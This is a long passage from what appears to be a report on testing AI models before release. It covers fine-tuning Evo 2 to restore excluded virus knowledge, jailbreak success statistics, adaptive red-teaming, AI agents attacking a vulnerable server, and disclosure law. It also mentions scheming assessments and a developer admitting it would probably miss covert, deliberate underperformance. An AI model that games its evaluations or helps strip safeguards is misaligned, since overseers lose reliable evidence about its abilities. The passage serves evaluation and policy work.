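Evo 2 only continues DNA sequences, so a refusal rate would be meaningless for it. Its developers instead excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes people, other animals and plants, from the training data. They then found that the model was poor at predicting these viruses' sequences and the effects of mutations in their proteins. This was good practice, and more than many research releases get. The tests showed what the published model could do, but the weights were public, so others could modify the model, and the tests didn't show what a modified version could do.

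In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Evo 2 on viruses that infect humans and tested it on viral sequences it had not seen. The fine-tuned model predicted these sequences better than the original did. It also outperformed a copy fine-tuned on viruses that infect bacteria, so the improvement did not come simply from extra training on viruses of any kind.

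The researchers also tested whether the model could recognise variants of the COVID‑19 virus that escape the immune system, although the fine-tuning data did not include that virus. It scored 0.6 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so given one variant that escapes and one that doesn't, it would rank them correctly about 60% of the time. This is a weak ability, and recognising a variant falls far short of designing a working virus. The study is good evidence that fine-tuning can partly restore what the developers excluded, but it does little to show that the restored model is dangerous.

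Leaving the data out was still worthwhile, because someone has to retrain the model before it is useful for these viruses. But scientists who study vaccines or antiviral drugs have good reason to train Evo 2 on human viruses, and one of them may well publish the result, which an attacker could then use. The developers of a model like this should therefore retrain a copy themselves on the missing data before they publish the weights. If the retrained copy worries them, they can first offer the model through a hosted service or to vetted laboratories.

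## Deciding how much testing is enough and who should do it

Testers can always try one more attack, so a developer needs a way to decide when to stop. How much testing is enough depends mainly on how many attempts a real attacker will get.

### From one attempt to many

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then k attempts succeed at least once with probability

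1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If an attack works once in 1,000 tries on average, an attacker whom the provider bans after 20 attempts has a 2% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.999²⁰). An attacker who can make 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

The same test result can therefore be good enough for a monitored service but nearly useless for open weights, where nobody limits the number of attempts and retraining can make the measured p irrelevant.

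Even the best hosted models need a limit on attempts. The lowest break rate in Gray Swan's November contest was 0.3% per attempt. At that rate, an attacker would have about a 6% chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts, and about a 95% chance in 1,000.

But a ban only limits attempts per account, so an attacker with 50 accounts can still make 1,000 attempts. A popular service also has more than one attacker. If 1,000 people each make 20 attempts at p = 0.1%, about 20 of them will succeed. That may be tolerable if each success produces one bad answer, but not if a success is a universal jailbreak that the finder can post online.

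### What a run of failures proves

Suppose testers make n attempts and none succeeds. If p were really 0.1%, the chance of such a clean run would be 0.999ⁿ, which drops to 5% when

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

If about 3,000 attempts all fail, the chance that any one attempt succeeds is below 0.1%, with 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts approximates this upper limit, giving 1% after 300 attempts without a success and 10% after 30.

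One success raises the number of attempts needed for the same limit to about 4,700, and two raise it to about 6,300. Testers should choose the number of attempts before they start, because adding more until the result looks acceptable lowers the real confidence below 95%.

A developer can also base the amount of testing on how many attempts an attacker gets. If it wants an attacker with k attempts to succeed no more than 5% of the time, its testers need to make k × ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 attempts without a success, or about 58 for each attempt the attacker gets. That is roughly 1,170 for an attacker with 20 attempts and 58,000 for one with 1,000. Reliable bans limit an attacker's attempts, so they reduce the amount of testing a provider needs, as long as someone has checked that the bans work.

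### Where the calculation fails

The limit applies only to the kinds of attack the testers tried. If they sent 3,000 role-play requests in English, they learned almost nothing about requests in code or in Welsh. An attacker who finds a method that works nine times in ten rarely needs a second attempt. Most of the attacker's effort will have gone into finding the method, and p does not measure that effort.

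The attempts may also not be independent. Testers often reach 3,000 prompts by writing 100 and rewording each one 30 times. If all the versions of a prompt succeed or fail together, the testers have effectively made only 100 attempts, and the upper limit on p is 3% instead of 0.1%. An attacker with 20 varied attempts could then have up to a 45% chance of success instead of 2%. Reports should therefore give the number of distinct attacks as well as the total number of attempts.

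### How many times to repeat a capability test

Tests of what a model can do need repeating too, because the same model can succeed on one run and fail on the next. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, measured this variation. Four models each attacked the same kind of deliberately vulnerable server 100 times, with the same instructions and controlling software. The server had three weaknesses: a web shop open to malicious database commands, a login with a weak password, and a file server that let anyone in.

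| Model | Runs that exploited all three weaknesses | Most common reason for falling short |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 of 100 | It gave up early. |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 of 100 | Anthropic's servers were overloaded. |
| GPT‑4o-mini | 56 of 100 | It ran out of its 25 steps. |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 25 of 100 | It declared the job finished too soon. |

A tester who ran the Qwen model once would have had a 75% chance of missing its ability to complete the attack. With five runs, the chance would still have been 24%. Earlier studies of this kind typically ran each model between one and ten times.

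Erdem recommends at least 30 runs. For a success rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points either way with 30 runs and about 10 with 100. Thirty runs are enough to distinguish a model that succeeds half the time from one that succeeds 19% of the time, but not models whose success rates are closer together.

The study's runs were also not independent. Claude's success rate against the web shop fell from 84% in its first 50 runs to 54% in its last 50, because the server errors came in clusters and cut 39 runs short. An earlier draft had counted these errors as safety refusals and reported a 42% refusal rate. Claude also ran at a different randomness setting from the other three models by mistake. The study is therefore better evidence about sample size than about which model is the best hacker. All four models are also now old.

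Thirty runs may be impractical when each one takes hours, but fewer are needed if the result is lopsided. GPT‑6.2 Astra broke into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network in all 12 runs, which puts its true success rate above 78% with 95% confidence. That is enough to conclude that the model has the ability. Twelve failures would have been much less informative, because a model that succeeds 20% of the time fails 12 times in a row about 7% of the time.

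### Fixed and adaptive test sets

More attempts help little if they repeat the same unsuccessful idea. An adaptive test uses each result to choose the next attack. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with replaying a fixed set of prompts. In its system, one model writes a test, the target model responds, and a third model judges the response. The system tests every risk category once, then returns more often to categories where the target has failed, while still checking those with few results.

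The Microsoft researchers tested seven recent models on three collections of cases, two for text and one for agents with simulated tools. Adaptive testing found a higher failure rate than fixed-set testing for every model with results from both.

The most detailed experiment used Kimi K2.6 as the target and tried all 49 pairings of seven challengers (the attacking models) with seven judges. Replaying the fixed prompts produced failure rates between 0% and 5.5%, depending on the judge, while the adaptive runs produced rates between 8.1% and 77%. The choice of challenger accounted for about 74% of the variation among the adaptive runs, and the choice of judge for about 6%. The average failure rate was 58% with GPT‑5.5 as challenger and between 13% and 26% with each of the other six. A developer that tests with a weak challenger can therefore make its model look several times safer than it would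 look against a strong challenger.

These rates don't measure how often Kimi fails in ordinary use, because the adaptive system is designed to return to weak spots. The failures also include false statements and needless refusals, so 77% is not a jailbreak rate. Each pairing ran once and the paper gives no confidence intervals, but the gap between fixed and adaptive testing appeared with every judge.

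The paper also offers a stable failure rate as a possible sign that testers can stop. With GPT‑5.5 as challenger, the running failure rate moved by no more than 1.5 points between 225 and 285 cases, whichever model judged. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because any running average moves less as cases accumulate. Even if all of the last 15 cases had failed, the average would have risen by only about two points. Testers would do better to count the new kinds of failure in the last few hundred attempts and continue while new ones keep appearing.

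A developer needs both fixed-plan and adaptive testing. The 3,000-attempt calculation requires a fixed plan because adaptive attempts depend on earlier ones. Adaptive testing is better at finding attacks to include in the plan.

### Choosing the testers

Different testers find different problems. The table compares six kinds, including other AI models.

| Tester | What they are best placed to find | Access they need | What independence costs |
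|---|---|---|---|
| In-house staff | Flaws in how the model was trained or how its safeguards fit together | Everything, including weights and filter rules | Staff need a separate line of reporting and the power to delay a release. |
| Domain experts | Whether an answer would really help someone make a weapon or break into a network | A version without refusals, and time to read long answers | Qualified people are scarce, and the developer usually chooses and pays them. |
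| Contractors | Many jailbreaks in a short time | The complete service, preferably with a view of which layer blocked them | They may want another contract, so the developer should guarantee payment whatever they find. |
| Government institutes | Threats to national security, and failures that need costly test ranges | Versions with and without safeguards, before release | The developer gives up some control over the findings and the timetable. |
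| The public | Tricks and everyday harms that specialists overlook | An ordinary account, or the weights if they are public | The developer pays prizes and spreads knowledge of attacks. |
| Other models | Thousands of variations on a known attack | A programming interface with high usage limits | Computing is cheap, but a model from the same developer may share the target's blind spots. |

Technical staff are a poor substitute for testers with other expertise. Majumdar and colleagues point out that policy experts are better at spotting conflicts with regulation, and domain specialists are better at judging real-world effects. Most employees who red-team models have limited knowledge of languages, culture, history, law or ethics, and most testing is in English. A developer about to launch in Indonesia may learn more from a week of testing by two Indonesian speakers than from another 10,000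 English prompts.

Some outside testers specialise in a single danger. For GPT‑5.6 Sol, Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists strategic deception, scheming and sabotage as the subjects of its assessment. A good result there should not reassure anyone about biology. Thinking Machines avoided this problem with Inkling by giving four outside organisations different subjects to test.

Rival developers are an unusual source of expertise. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reports that Anthropic wanted to compare findings because no single team can explore all the useful test scenarios. Rivals have the skills and no wish to flatter each other, but knowing that their own models will be tested next may make them more lenient.

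The public can supply far more attempts than any hired team. EA Crux Project's *Evals & Red-teaming* describes a contest run by the UK institute and Gray Swan in which people made 1.8 million attacks on 22 models and broke every model. Almost any model will break at least once under that many attempts, so the useful result is how often each model broke and on what.

### What outsiders get to see

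An outside tester with only an ordinary account can test the safeguards but learns little about what the model could do without them. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes giving outside organisations broader access, including early versions of models. Those working on hacking and biology tested versions with and without safeguards, and several others could read the model's written reasoning directly.

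METR got more access when it reviewed several companies. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company shared its most capable internal models, their raw reasoning, and private information about how it used and monitored AI. In return, the companies decided which private information METR could publish. Readers of such a report get better-informed conclusions but can't check all the evidence for them.

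Access for outsiders is also narrower than some developers have promised. In September 2026, OpenAI said that outside groups would be able to assess models during training, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the company named no partner and set no terms of access. When OpenAI named its four embedded assessors in November, critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the arrangement fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve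 OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. The restriction on conversations matters because employees know which results surprised them and which tests they skipped, and an outsider who needs permission for each conversation may never learn whom to ask.

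Government institutes do not depend on developers for income, but they do depend on them for access to models. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes a system that relies on companies' voluntary cooperation. In September 2026, Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) relayed reports that neither company would give the UK institute new models to test. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined. The institute later published results for Astra, but not until three months after its release.

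An institute's approval cannot replace the developer's own testing. The UK AI Security Institute considers the science too young for independent evaluations to certify that a system is safe. It values independent evaluators partly because they can check companies' claims and choose which risks to examine without a conflict of interest. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents developers, recommends that its members bring in outsiders "where appropriate", at the time and depth most likely to produce useful results. That flexibility makes sense technically, but it lets the company choose what is tested. A developer that wants credit for independent testing should let the outsider choose at least some of the tests and publish the findings without the developer's approval, except for details that would help an attacker.

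### How incentives shape what gets tested

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or closely related work at technology companies, universities and government projects. The interviewees' accounts show how a company can employ testers and still avoid hearing bad news.

The testing mostly came late. Eleven described starting after the software had been built, and four said they sometimes started just before release. By then, fixing a serious problem was expensive and delayed the product. One tester recalled a boss hinting on the fifth day that the red team should let the defenders win. Another team broke into the system behind a weather-prediction product and could pause its sensors. The managers at first liked some of the team's fake disaster reports and thought of using them for promotion, but they ordered the team to stop once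 they understood the problem.

Compliance concerns narrowed the testing at other organisations. One expert received a list of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether a government chatbot would repeat them. Testing against such a list gives a clear pass rate but misses any harm that doesn't involve a listed term. An engineer at an online shopping company said it aimed to be the second-least compliant in its industry, because regulators would go after the worst.

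One interviewee said that insiders who knew how the developers had trained a model looked for flaws along the same lines and became less creative. Testing teams were also often junior. On one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers, and another team consisted of four part-time interns.

The interviews can't show how common any of this is, because the sample is small, participants recruited one another, and more than half had under a year's experience. The largest American developers may have stronger teams, but they face the same pressure from launch dates. A developer can reduce that pressure by setting the test plan and budget before anyone sees results, and by having the testers report to someone whose bonus does not depend on the launch. It should also record any test that a manager stops, and the reason.

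### When the time runs short

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time and resources it gave to safety testing. The report, summarised in *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), drew on eight people familiar with the matter and said that staff and outside groups had recently had only days for their assessments. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, testers had days for o3, compared with six months for GPT‑4. One tester, quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, said that this was the time for more caution.

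OpenAI described its process differently that July, in survey answers in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025). It said that outside assessors of o3, including the US and UK institutes, METR and Apollo, had received early versions as well as the final launch candidates. Both accounts could be true, since a group might have had an early version for weeks and the final one for days. OpenAI did not say how long any assessor had access, so its answers don't settle the question.

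Short periods have continued, as with Apollo's three days on GPT‑6 Astra.

A short deadline weakens some tests more than others. Automated tools can make 3,000 attempts overnight, so a shorter schedule need not weaken their results. Experts can't read or plan ten times faster, and a laboratory study may take months whatever the launch date. Early access to the model helps with these slower tests, but someone still has to repeat the important ones on the final version, because later training can change what the model can do and what it refuses to do. A system card should list how many days each outside group had with each version.

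### Two worked budgets

The figures in these two budgets are illustrative. They assume a day of staff time costs $1,000 and a day of an outside expert's time costs $2,000.

In the first example, a small company has adapted an open model with 8 billion parameters and plans to publish the new weights. The original developer has already published a worst-case study.

| Work | Staff days | Outside days | Computing | Cost |
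|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send harmful and harmless requests to the version for release | 2 | 0 | $200 | $2,200 |
| Remove the refusals in several ways and repeat the requests | 5 | 0 | $1,500 | $6,500 |
| Run dangerous tasks 1,500 times on the altered copy | 4 | 0 | $1,500 | $5,500 |
| Have experts read the best answers | 0 | 4 | $0 | $8,000 |
| Follow up any worrying score | 5 | 0 | $0 | $5,000 |
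| Write the report | 2 | 0 | $0 | $2,000 |
| **Total** | **18** | **4** | **$3,200** | **$29,200** |

The company doesn't pay for thousands of jailbreak attempts, because anyone can remove the refusals. It runs 20 dangerous tasks 30 times each, then runs the three most worrying ones another 300 times. If the model fails a task all 30 times, its true success rate could still be almost 10%, and someone with the weights can easily make 100 attempts. Another 300 failures would lower that upper limit to about 1%. If the altered copy does well on the tasks, the $5,000 for follow-up won't be enough, and the company should postpone the release while it finds a partner with more expertise.

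The second budget is for a frontier model on a hosted service with several layers of safeguards. The developer expects to ban most attackers within 20 attempts and wants p below 0.1% for each of three kinds of attack in both biology and hacking. That takes six sets of 3,000 attempts, or 18,000 in all.

| Work | Staff days | Outside days | Computing, accounts and prizes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
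| Measure dangerous abilities with refusals off | 200 | 100 | $400,000 | $800,000 |
| Make 18,000 planned attempts on the full service | 30 | 0 | $36,000 | $66,000 |
| Run adaptive automated attacks | 60 | 0 | $500,000 | $560,000 |
| Hire skilled human attackers | 20 | 200 | $0 | $420,000 |
| Run misuse campaigns from ordinary accounts | 40 | 0 | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| Test harmless requests and long legitimate jobs | 40 | 0 | $60,000 | $100,000 |
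| Hold a public contest | 30 | 0 | $250,000 | $280,000 |
| Support government and non-profit testers | 60 | 0 | $0 | $60,000 |
| Retest after fixes | – | – | – | $464,000 |
| **Total** | **480** | **300** | **$1,256,000** | **$2,800,000** |

The totals for days and computing leave out retesting, which the developer can't plan in detail until it knows what failed. The 18,000 planned attempts take up only about 2% of the money, so the developer has little reason to cut them. To have 95% confidence in all six limits at once, it would need about 4,800 attempts in each set instead of 3,000, which would add about $22,000 in computing costs.

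Most of the money goes to measuring the model's abilities and to attackers who can adapt, which are also the hardest parts to speed up. Ten outside attackers would need four weeks to complete their 200 days of work. Forty could finish in one week, but if the model launched right after that, the developer would have no time to fix what they found.

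## Justifying the choice of tests

The justification for a choice of tests has to start with the argument for release, which determines which results matter. Otherwise, a developer can test the wrong things even with a detailed plan and a generous budget.

### Four arguments for a release

Developers mostly use four arguments, often in combination.

| Argument | Premises | Testing it requires | Release types it can support |
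|---|---|---|---|
| **Inability:** the model cannot do the harm. | The harm takes a particular ability. The model lacks it, however hard an attacker tries to bring it out. Better tools will not soon supply it. | Capability tests with refusals off and strong elicitation, plus malicious fine-tuning if outsiders will hold the weights | All |
| **Safeguards:** the developer's protections prevent the harm. | Every route to the dangerous ability passes through the safeguards. Getting past them is rare or expensive. The provider will notice failures and repair them. | Adaptive attacks on the whole system, by every route, including theft | Hosted access, vetted access and closed development |
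| **Marginal risk:** the release adds little. | People can already get the same help elsewhere, about as easily and cheaply. | The same tests on the new model and the alternatives, with equal effort, or an uplift study | Mainly open weights and research releases |
| **Benefit:** the gain to defenders outweighs the risk. | Defenders will use the model to prevent harm. They will act before attackers catch up. The harm they prevent exceeds the harm the release causes. | Tests of both defensive and offensive work, and evidence of how quickly defenders act on what they find | Mainly vetted access |

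The best justification for publishing a model's weights is that the model lacks the dangerous ability, because this does not depend on anything an attacker can remove. A developer can sometimes argue this with little extra testing by comparing the model with an older one. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes relative capability assessments, in which testers check, for example, whether a new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than one they have already evaluated. The argument fails if the older model was poorly assessed, or if testers worked harder to bring out its ability than the new model's. The developer also has to state which results would show that the model has the ability. METR pointed out that OpenAI published no such criteria for gpt-oss.

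An argument from safeguards can work for any model that stays on the developer's computers, but it is easy to neglect the premise that the safeguards cover every route to the model. An attacker who steals the weights bypasses the filters, so the evidence has to include security tests as well as jailbreak attempts. For a model still in training, isolation and monitoring take the place of filters, as in OpenAI's safety cases for training.

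Benefit is the hardest of the four to test. Mozilla's 271 fixes with Claude Mythos Preview are good evidence that defenders can use the model, but nobody has a matching count of what attackers would have done with it. The benefits and harms also tend to fall on different people. A software company with a security team may patch a flaw in days, while a small hospital that runs the software takes months to install the patch and remains at risk until it does.

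A developer can use different arguments for different fields and users. For example, OpenAI rated GPT‑6 Astra below High in AI self-improvement, relied on safeguards when giving the public access to its biology and hacking abilities, and gave vetted defenders more access because of the benefit.

Two arguments can also cover the same danger, but as with refusals and filters, the second adds little if both tend to fail together. For example, a red team that knows little biology may miss both the model's ability and the jailbreaks that bring it out.

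Developers of open-weight models have fewer options. Once such a model can do the harm, its developer can't rely on safeguards and has to argue either that the release adds little risk or that defenders will gain more than attackers. Evidence for the first claim is much easier to collect, so low marginal risk has become the usual defence of strong open models.

### Marginal risk

More exactly, marginal risk is the expected harm with the release minus the expected harm without it.

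Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues gave the best-known account of how to assess it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). Their framework has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them.
4. Gather evidence of how much open models add to the risk.
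5. Assess how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Both people and models can write convincing phishing emails, and mail filters and browser warnings stop many such attacks whoever wrote the text. A test in which the model writes a good phishing email therefore completes only part of the framework's fourth step. Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to earlier research on several kinds of misuse and concluded that this research was not enough to establish the marginal risk of open models.

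Models are far more capable now, but according to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), red-team reports still rarely include a baseline for what motivated people could do with conventional tools such as web search. The exercises also tend to end when harmful content appears, so testers don't learn whether a user could have acted on it.

Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with other models, and Thinking Machines did the same for Inkling, but neither made a comparison with people using a search engine. The choice of baseline matters a great deal because a model might help a novice much more than a search engine would, but no more than the best existing open model. Its marginal risk would then be large compared with the search engine and close to zero compared with the open model.

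A comparison also has to account for how easily people can run each model. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) lists a standard version that needs at least 2 terabytes of graphics memory and a compressed one that needs 600 gigabytes. If compression reduces ability only slightly, the two versions would score about the same on a test of dangerous knowledge, but more people could run the compressed one.

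### When small steps add up

The main objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that many small increases can add up to a large one, because each release permanently raises the baseline for the next. Suppose everyone agrees that a four-point increase on a 100-point test of dangerous ability is immaterial. If ten developers in a row each publish a model that scores four points above the last, open models end up 40 points higher, though no single release made a material difference. Four points is a realistic step, since the retrained gpt-oss scored three to five points above DeepSeek's model on one set of biology tests.

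Developers can also cite each other's planned releases. If two companies are about to publish equally dangerous models, each can say that its own release won't matter because of the other's. Each may be right about its own release, but the two releases together make the dangerous ability public.

The same reasoning has weakened companies' pledges to pause. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally as they approach a danger threshold, some by making them depend on what competitors do. Reviewers for the index called this a "moving goalpost".

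A defender of marginal risk can answer that the objection is about developers as a group. If an equally capable model is already free to download, one company that withholds its own denies honest users a useful product and stops no attacker. This reply is good for a model that only matches what exists but poor for one that is slightly better, because withholding the better model does prevent some added risk, and the objection is that these slight improvements add up.

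One way to stop this drift is to set a fixed ceiling, a level of ability above which a developer will not publish weights even if its rivals have. OpenAI's High threshold in biology is similarly fixed because it compares the model with the tools available in 2021. But Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights are public, performs about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on the UK institute's simulated networks, so a company that set its hacking ceiling below that level would now be withholding a capability attackers already have. A ceiling is most useful in fields where no open model has passed it, and developers need to agree on it before one does.

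Thinking Machines, by contrast, does not treat low marginal risk as sufficient. It also considers whether the world is ready for the model, including whether organisations can patch early and catch attacks in progress. At each stage, the company would choose the most open form of release that the evidence supports, so a model held back today could be published later. But the company doesn't say what evidence of readiness would be enough, so a developer that wants to publish can usually find some evidence to justify it.

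The two approaches work better together, with a ceiling for the worst harms and a wider assessment below it. Developers could also show the drift by reporting the gap between their model and today's best open model alongside the gap between their model and the best open model of a year earlier. If all ten releases in the example came within a year, the last developer would report gaps of four and 40 points.

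### What the law and official guidance require

Governments mostly leave the choice of tests to developers and require them to document it. The table covers four sets of rules. NIST is the US standards agency.

| Rules | Status | Who they cover | What the developer documents | Comparison with what already exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | The duties began in August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the Commission can enforce them from August 2026. | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | A safety framework, and a report to the EU's AI Office on each model | A model similar to one already judged safe needs less testing. |
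| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | A public framework, and a public report on each new model | The definition of catastrophic risk leaves out information people can get from public sources other than AI models. |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | The same thresholds as California | Much the same as in California | The same exclusion as in California |
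| NIST's draft on misuse risk (AI 800-1) | Second draft issued in January 2025, voluntary | Developers of models with potential for serious misuse | The threats considered, the tests, and the grounds for accepting the remaining risk | It recommends assessing marginal risk. |

The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring the kind of argument described above. Signing it is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must show another way that it complies with the AI Act. A signatory's report on a model must explain why the remaining risks are acceptable, what the safety margin is, and what foreseeable conditions would make that explanation no longer true. The last requirement is unusual and useful. A developer that relies on account bans, for example, would have to recognise that its argument fails if someone steals the weights. The full report goes to the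 AI Office, but the public may see only a summary.

The AI Act exempts free and open-source models from several documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. Under the Code, signatories must also make their safeguards robust against attacks such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning, taking into account how they release the model. Refusals have held up so badly against tampering that the developer of a strong open model could hardly meet this standard with safeguards alone and would have to show that the model lacks the dangerous ability.

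A signatory can skip the independent outside evaluation that the Code otherwise calls for if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The earlier model must have been through the full assessment or have been on the market before the Code appeared. The provider must also know the earlier model well, which for another company's model means having its weights. The new model must score no more than negligibly higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks and must not create new ways of causing harm.

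This comparison is stricter than the usual one for marginal risk, because a rival's model doesn't become a safe reference merely by being available. It still has two weaknesses. Many models came out before July 2025 with little testing, and lightweight benchmarks can miss a difference that only appears with good tools, so a developer that uses this shortcut should test both models as agents.

California and New York require a less detailed argument but make more of it public. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) explains that under SB 53 a large developer has to review its framework at least once a year and publish a justification within 30 days of any "material modification", a term the law does not define. For New York, an amending bill introduced in the New York State Senate (2026) lists what a large developer's report on a new model must summarise:

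- its assessments of catastrophic risk
- the results of those assessments
- how far outside evaluators were involved
- the other steps it took to follow its own framework

The developer has to publish this by the time of release, and a system card can serve as the report. The developer may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe what it removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years. New York's wording closely follows California's, as the law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

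Both states' definitions of catastrophic risk include a version of marginal risk that avoids part of the small-steps problem. They exclude harm from information that is publicly accessible in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore cite a textbook as an existing source of the information, but not a rival's chatbot. However, the exclusion covers only information, and for any harm to count, the model must "materially contribute" to it. That wording leaves room for a company to argue that its model's contribution is immaterial when ten other models would have helped just as much.

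Neither law sets a minimum amount of testing. Developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which encourages them to be accurate but also vague, since a precise claim is easier to prove false. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey argues instead that mandated transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Both views can be right, because a rule can leave the choice of tests open and still let an inspector check that the tests took place.

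The laws also miss smaller models. The largest Llama 3.1 model is usually estimated to have used less than half of 10²⁶ operations. *California SB 53* (2025) itself includes a finding that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and may then need further legislation.

State law is still changing. Illinois has also enacted a frontier law. New York opened registration for large developers on 10 November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). A week later, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). On 18 November, California's governor proposed baseline safety standards and mandatory third-party oversight, which would fill the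 gap that critics see in SB 53. The proposal would also give the state emergency power to shut AI systems down, according to Rubio-Licht's *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (2026). A bipartisan draft in Congress would instead bar states from regulating model development for three years and require large developers to disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

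NIST's draft is the only one of the four that focuses on misuse. CDT and Data & Society, two non-profits that study technology policy, commented on the first version in 2024. They wanted red teams to learn the common ways around safeguards and to test models in realistic settings, and they asked for more openness about how developers decide what level of risk to tolerate. They also warned that a developer's assessment of its model may not apply to products that other companies build on it. NIST can't compel anyone to follow the guidance, but a developer that follows it will have written down most of what an outsider needs to check its reasoning.

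### What developers disclose

Many developers publish no safety results. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. It found that 31 had a published safety result for that specific model, and only nine had one at or before launch (China Economic Review, *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, 2026). The companies may have tested more models privately. But for open weights, a result published after launch comes too late to affect who gets the model.

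Model cards for open-weight models often contain little evidence even where they discuss safety. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that these cards frequently rely on broad disclaimers, such as warnings that the model may produce harmful content, without naming the test method, the failures the testers saw or the conditions under which safety breaks down. How much a card contains depends more on who made the model than on how popular it is, so a company that builds on an open model can't assume that a widely used one comes with better evidence.

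Agents are poorly documented too. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes a survey of 30 prominent agents at the end of 2025. Thirteen showed frontier levels of autonomy, and only four of those disclosed any safety evaluation of the agent itself. Tests of the underlying model don't cover the tools and permissions a product adds.

The next table compares OpenAI's account of GPT‑6 Astra with Inkling's model card.

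| What a reader needs | GPT‑6 Astra | Inkling's card |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Dangerous abilities in three fields, safeguards, use of tools and the model's own conduct | Everyday conversation, weapons, hacking and loss of control |
| Scores on dangerous tasks | Given, with warning scores for biology | Not given |
| Effort | Given for some tests, such as the 29 hours and up to 64 subagents for the first browser attack | Not given |
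| Outside testers | Several named, including Apollo with its three days of access | Mentioned but not named |
| Admitted weaknesses | OpenAI would probably miss covert, deliberate underperformance | Inkling sometimes complies with role-play and indirectly worded requests |

Inkling is a weaker model from a smaller company, so a shorter card is reasonable, but its choice of numbers is a problem. Inkling scored 98.6% on StrongREJECT, a test of harmful requests, but all nine models in the card's comparison scored between 98.0% and 99.8%, so the test hardly separates them. On the adversarial part of another test, FORTRESS, Inkling scored 78.0%, compared with 36.0% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 96.0% for Claude Fable 5. These scores mostly describe the published copy's refusals. For the versions with suppressed refusals, which bear directly on an open release, the card gives a conclusion but no scores.

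The company released Inkling on 15 July and published its fuller account, which named the outside testers, on 31 July. A developer of open weights should publish its reasons for choosing its tests before release because, unlike a hosted provider, it can't act on criticism that arrives afterwards.

More detailed reports also have gaps. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, 2025) checks the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, a checklist for reporting tests of chemical and biological ability. Each report left out useful details that another included, and all three were weak on examples of test material and exact elicitation conditions.

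Some of this takes little space to report. SecureBio states that it tested two pre-release versions of GPT‑5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026 with biological content filters off. A reader can infer roughly how much effort went into the tests, and that the results can support an argument that the model lacks a capability but not an argument that its safeguards work.

### A critical reading of the GPT‑6.2 card

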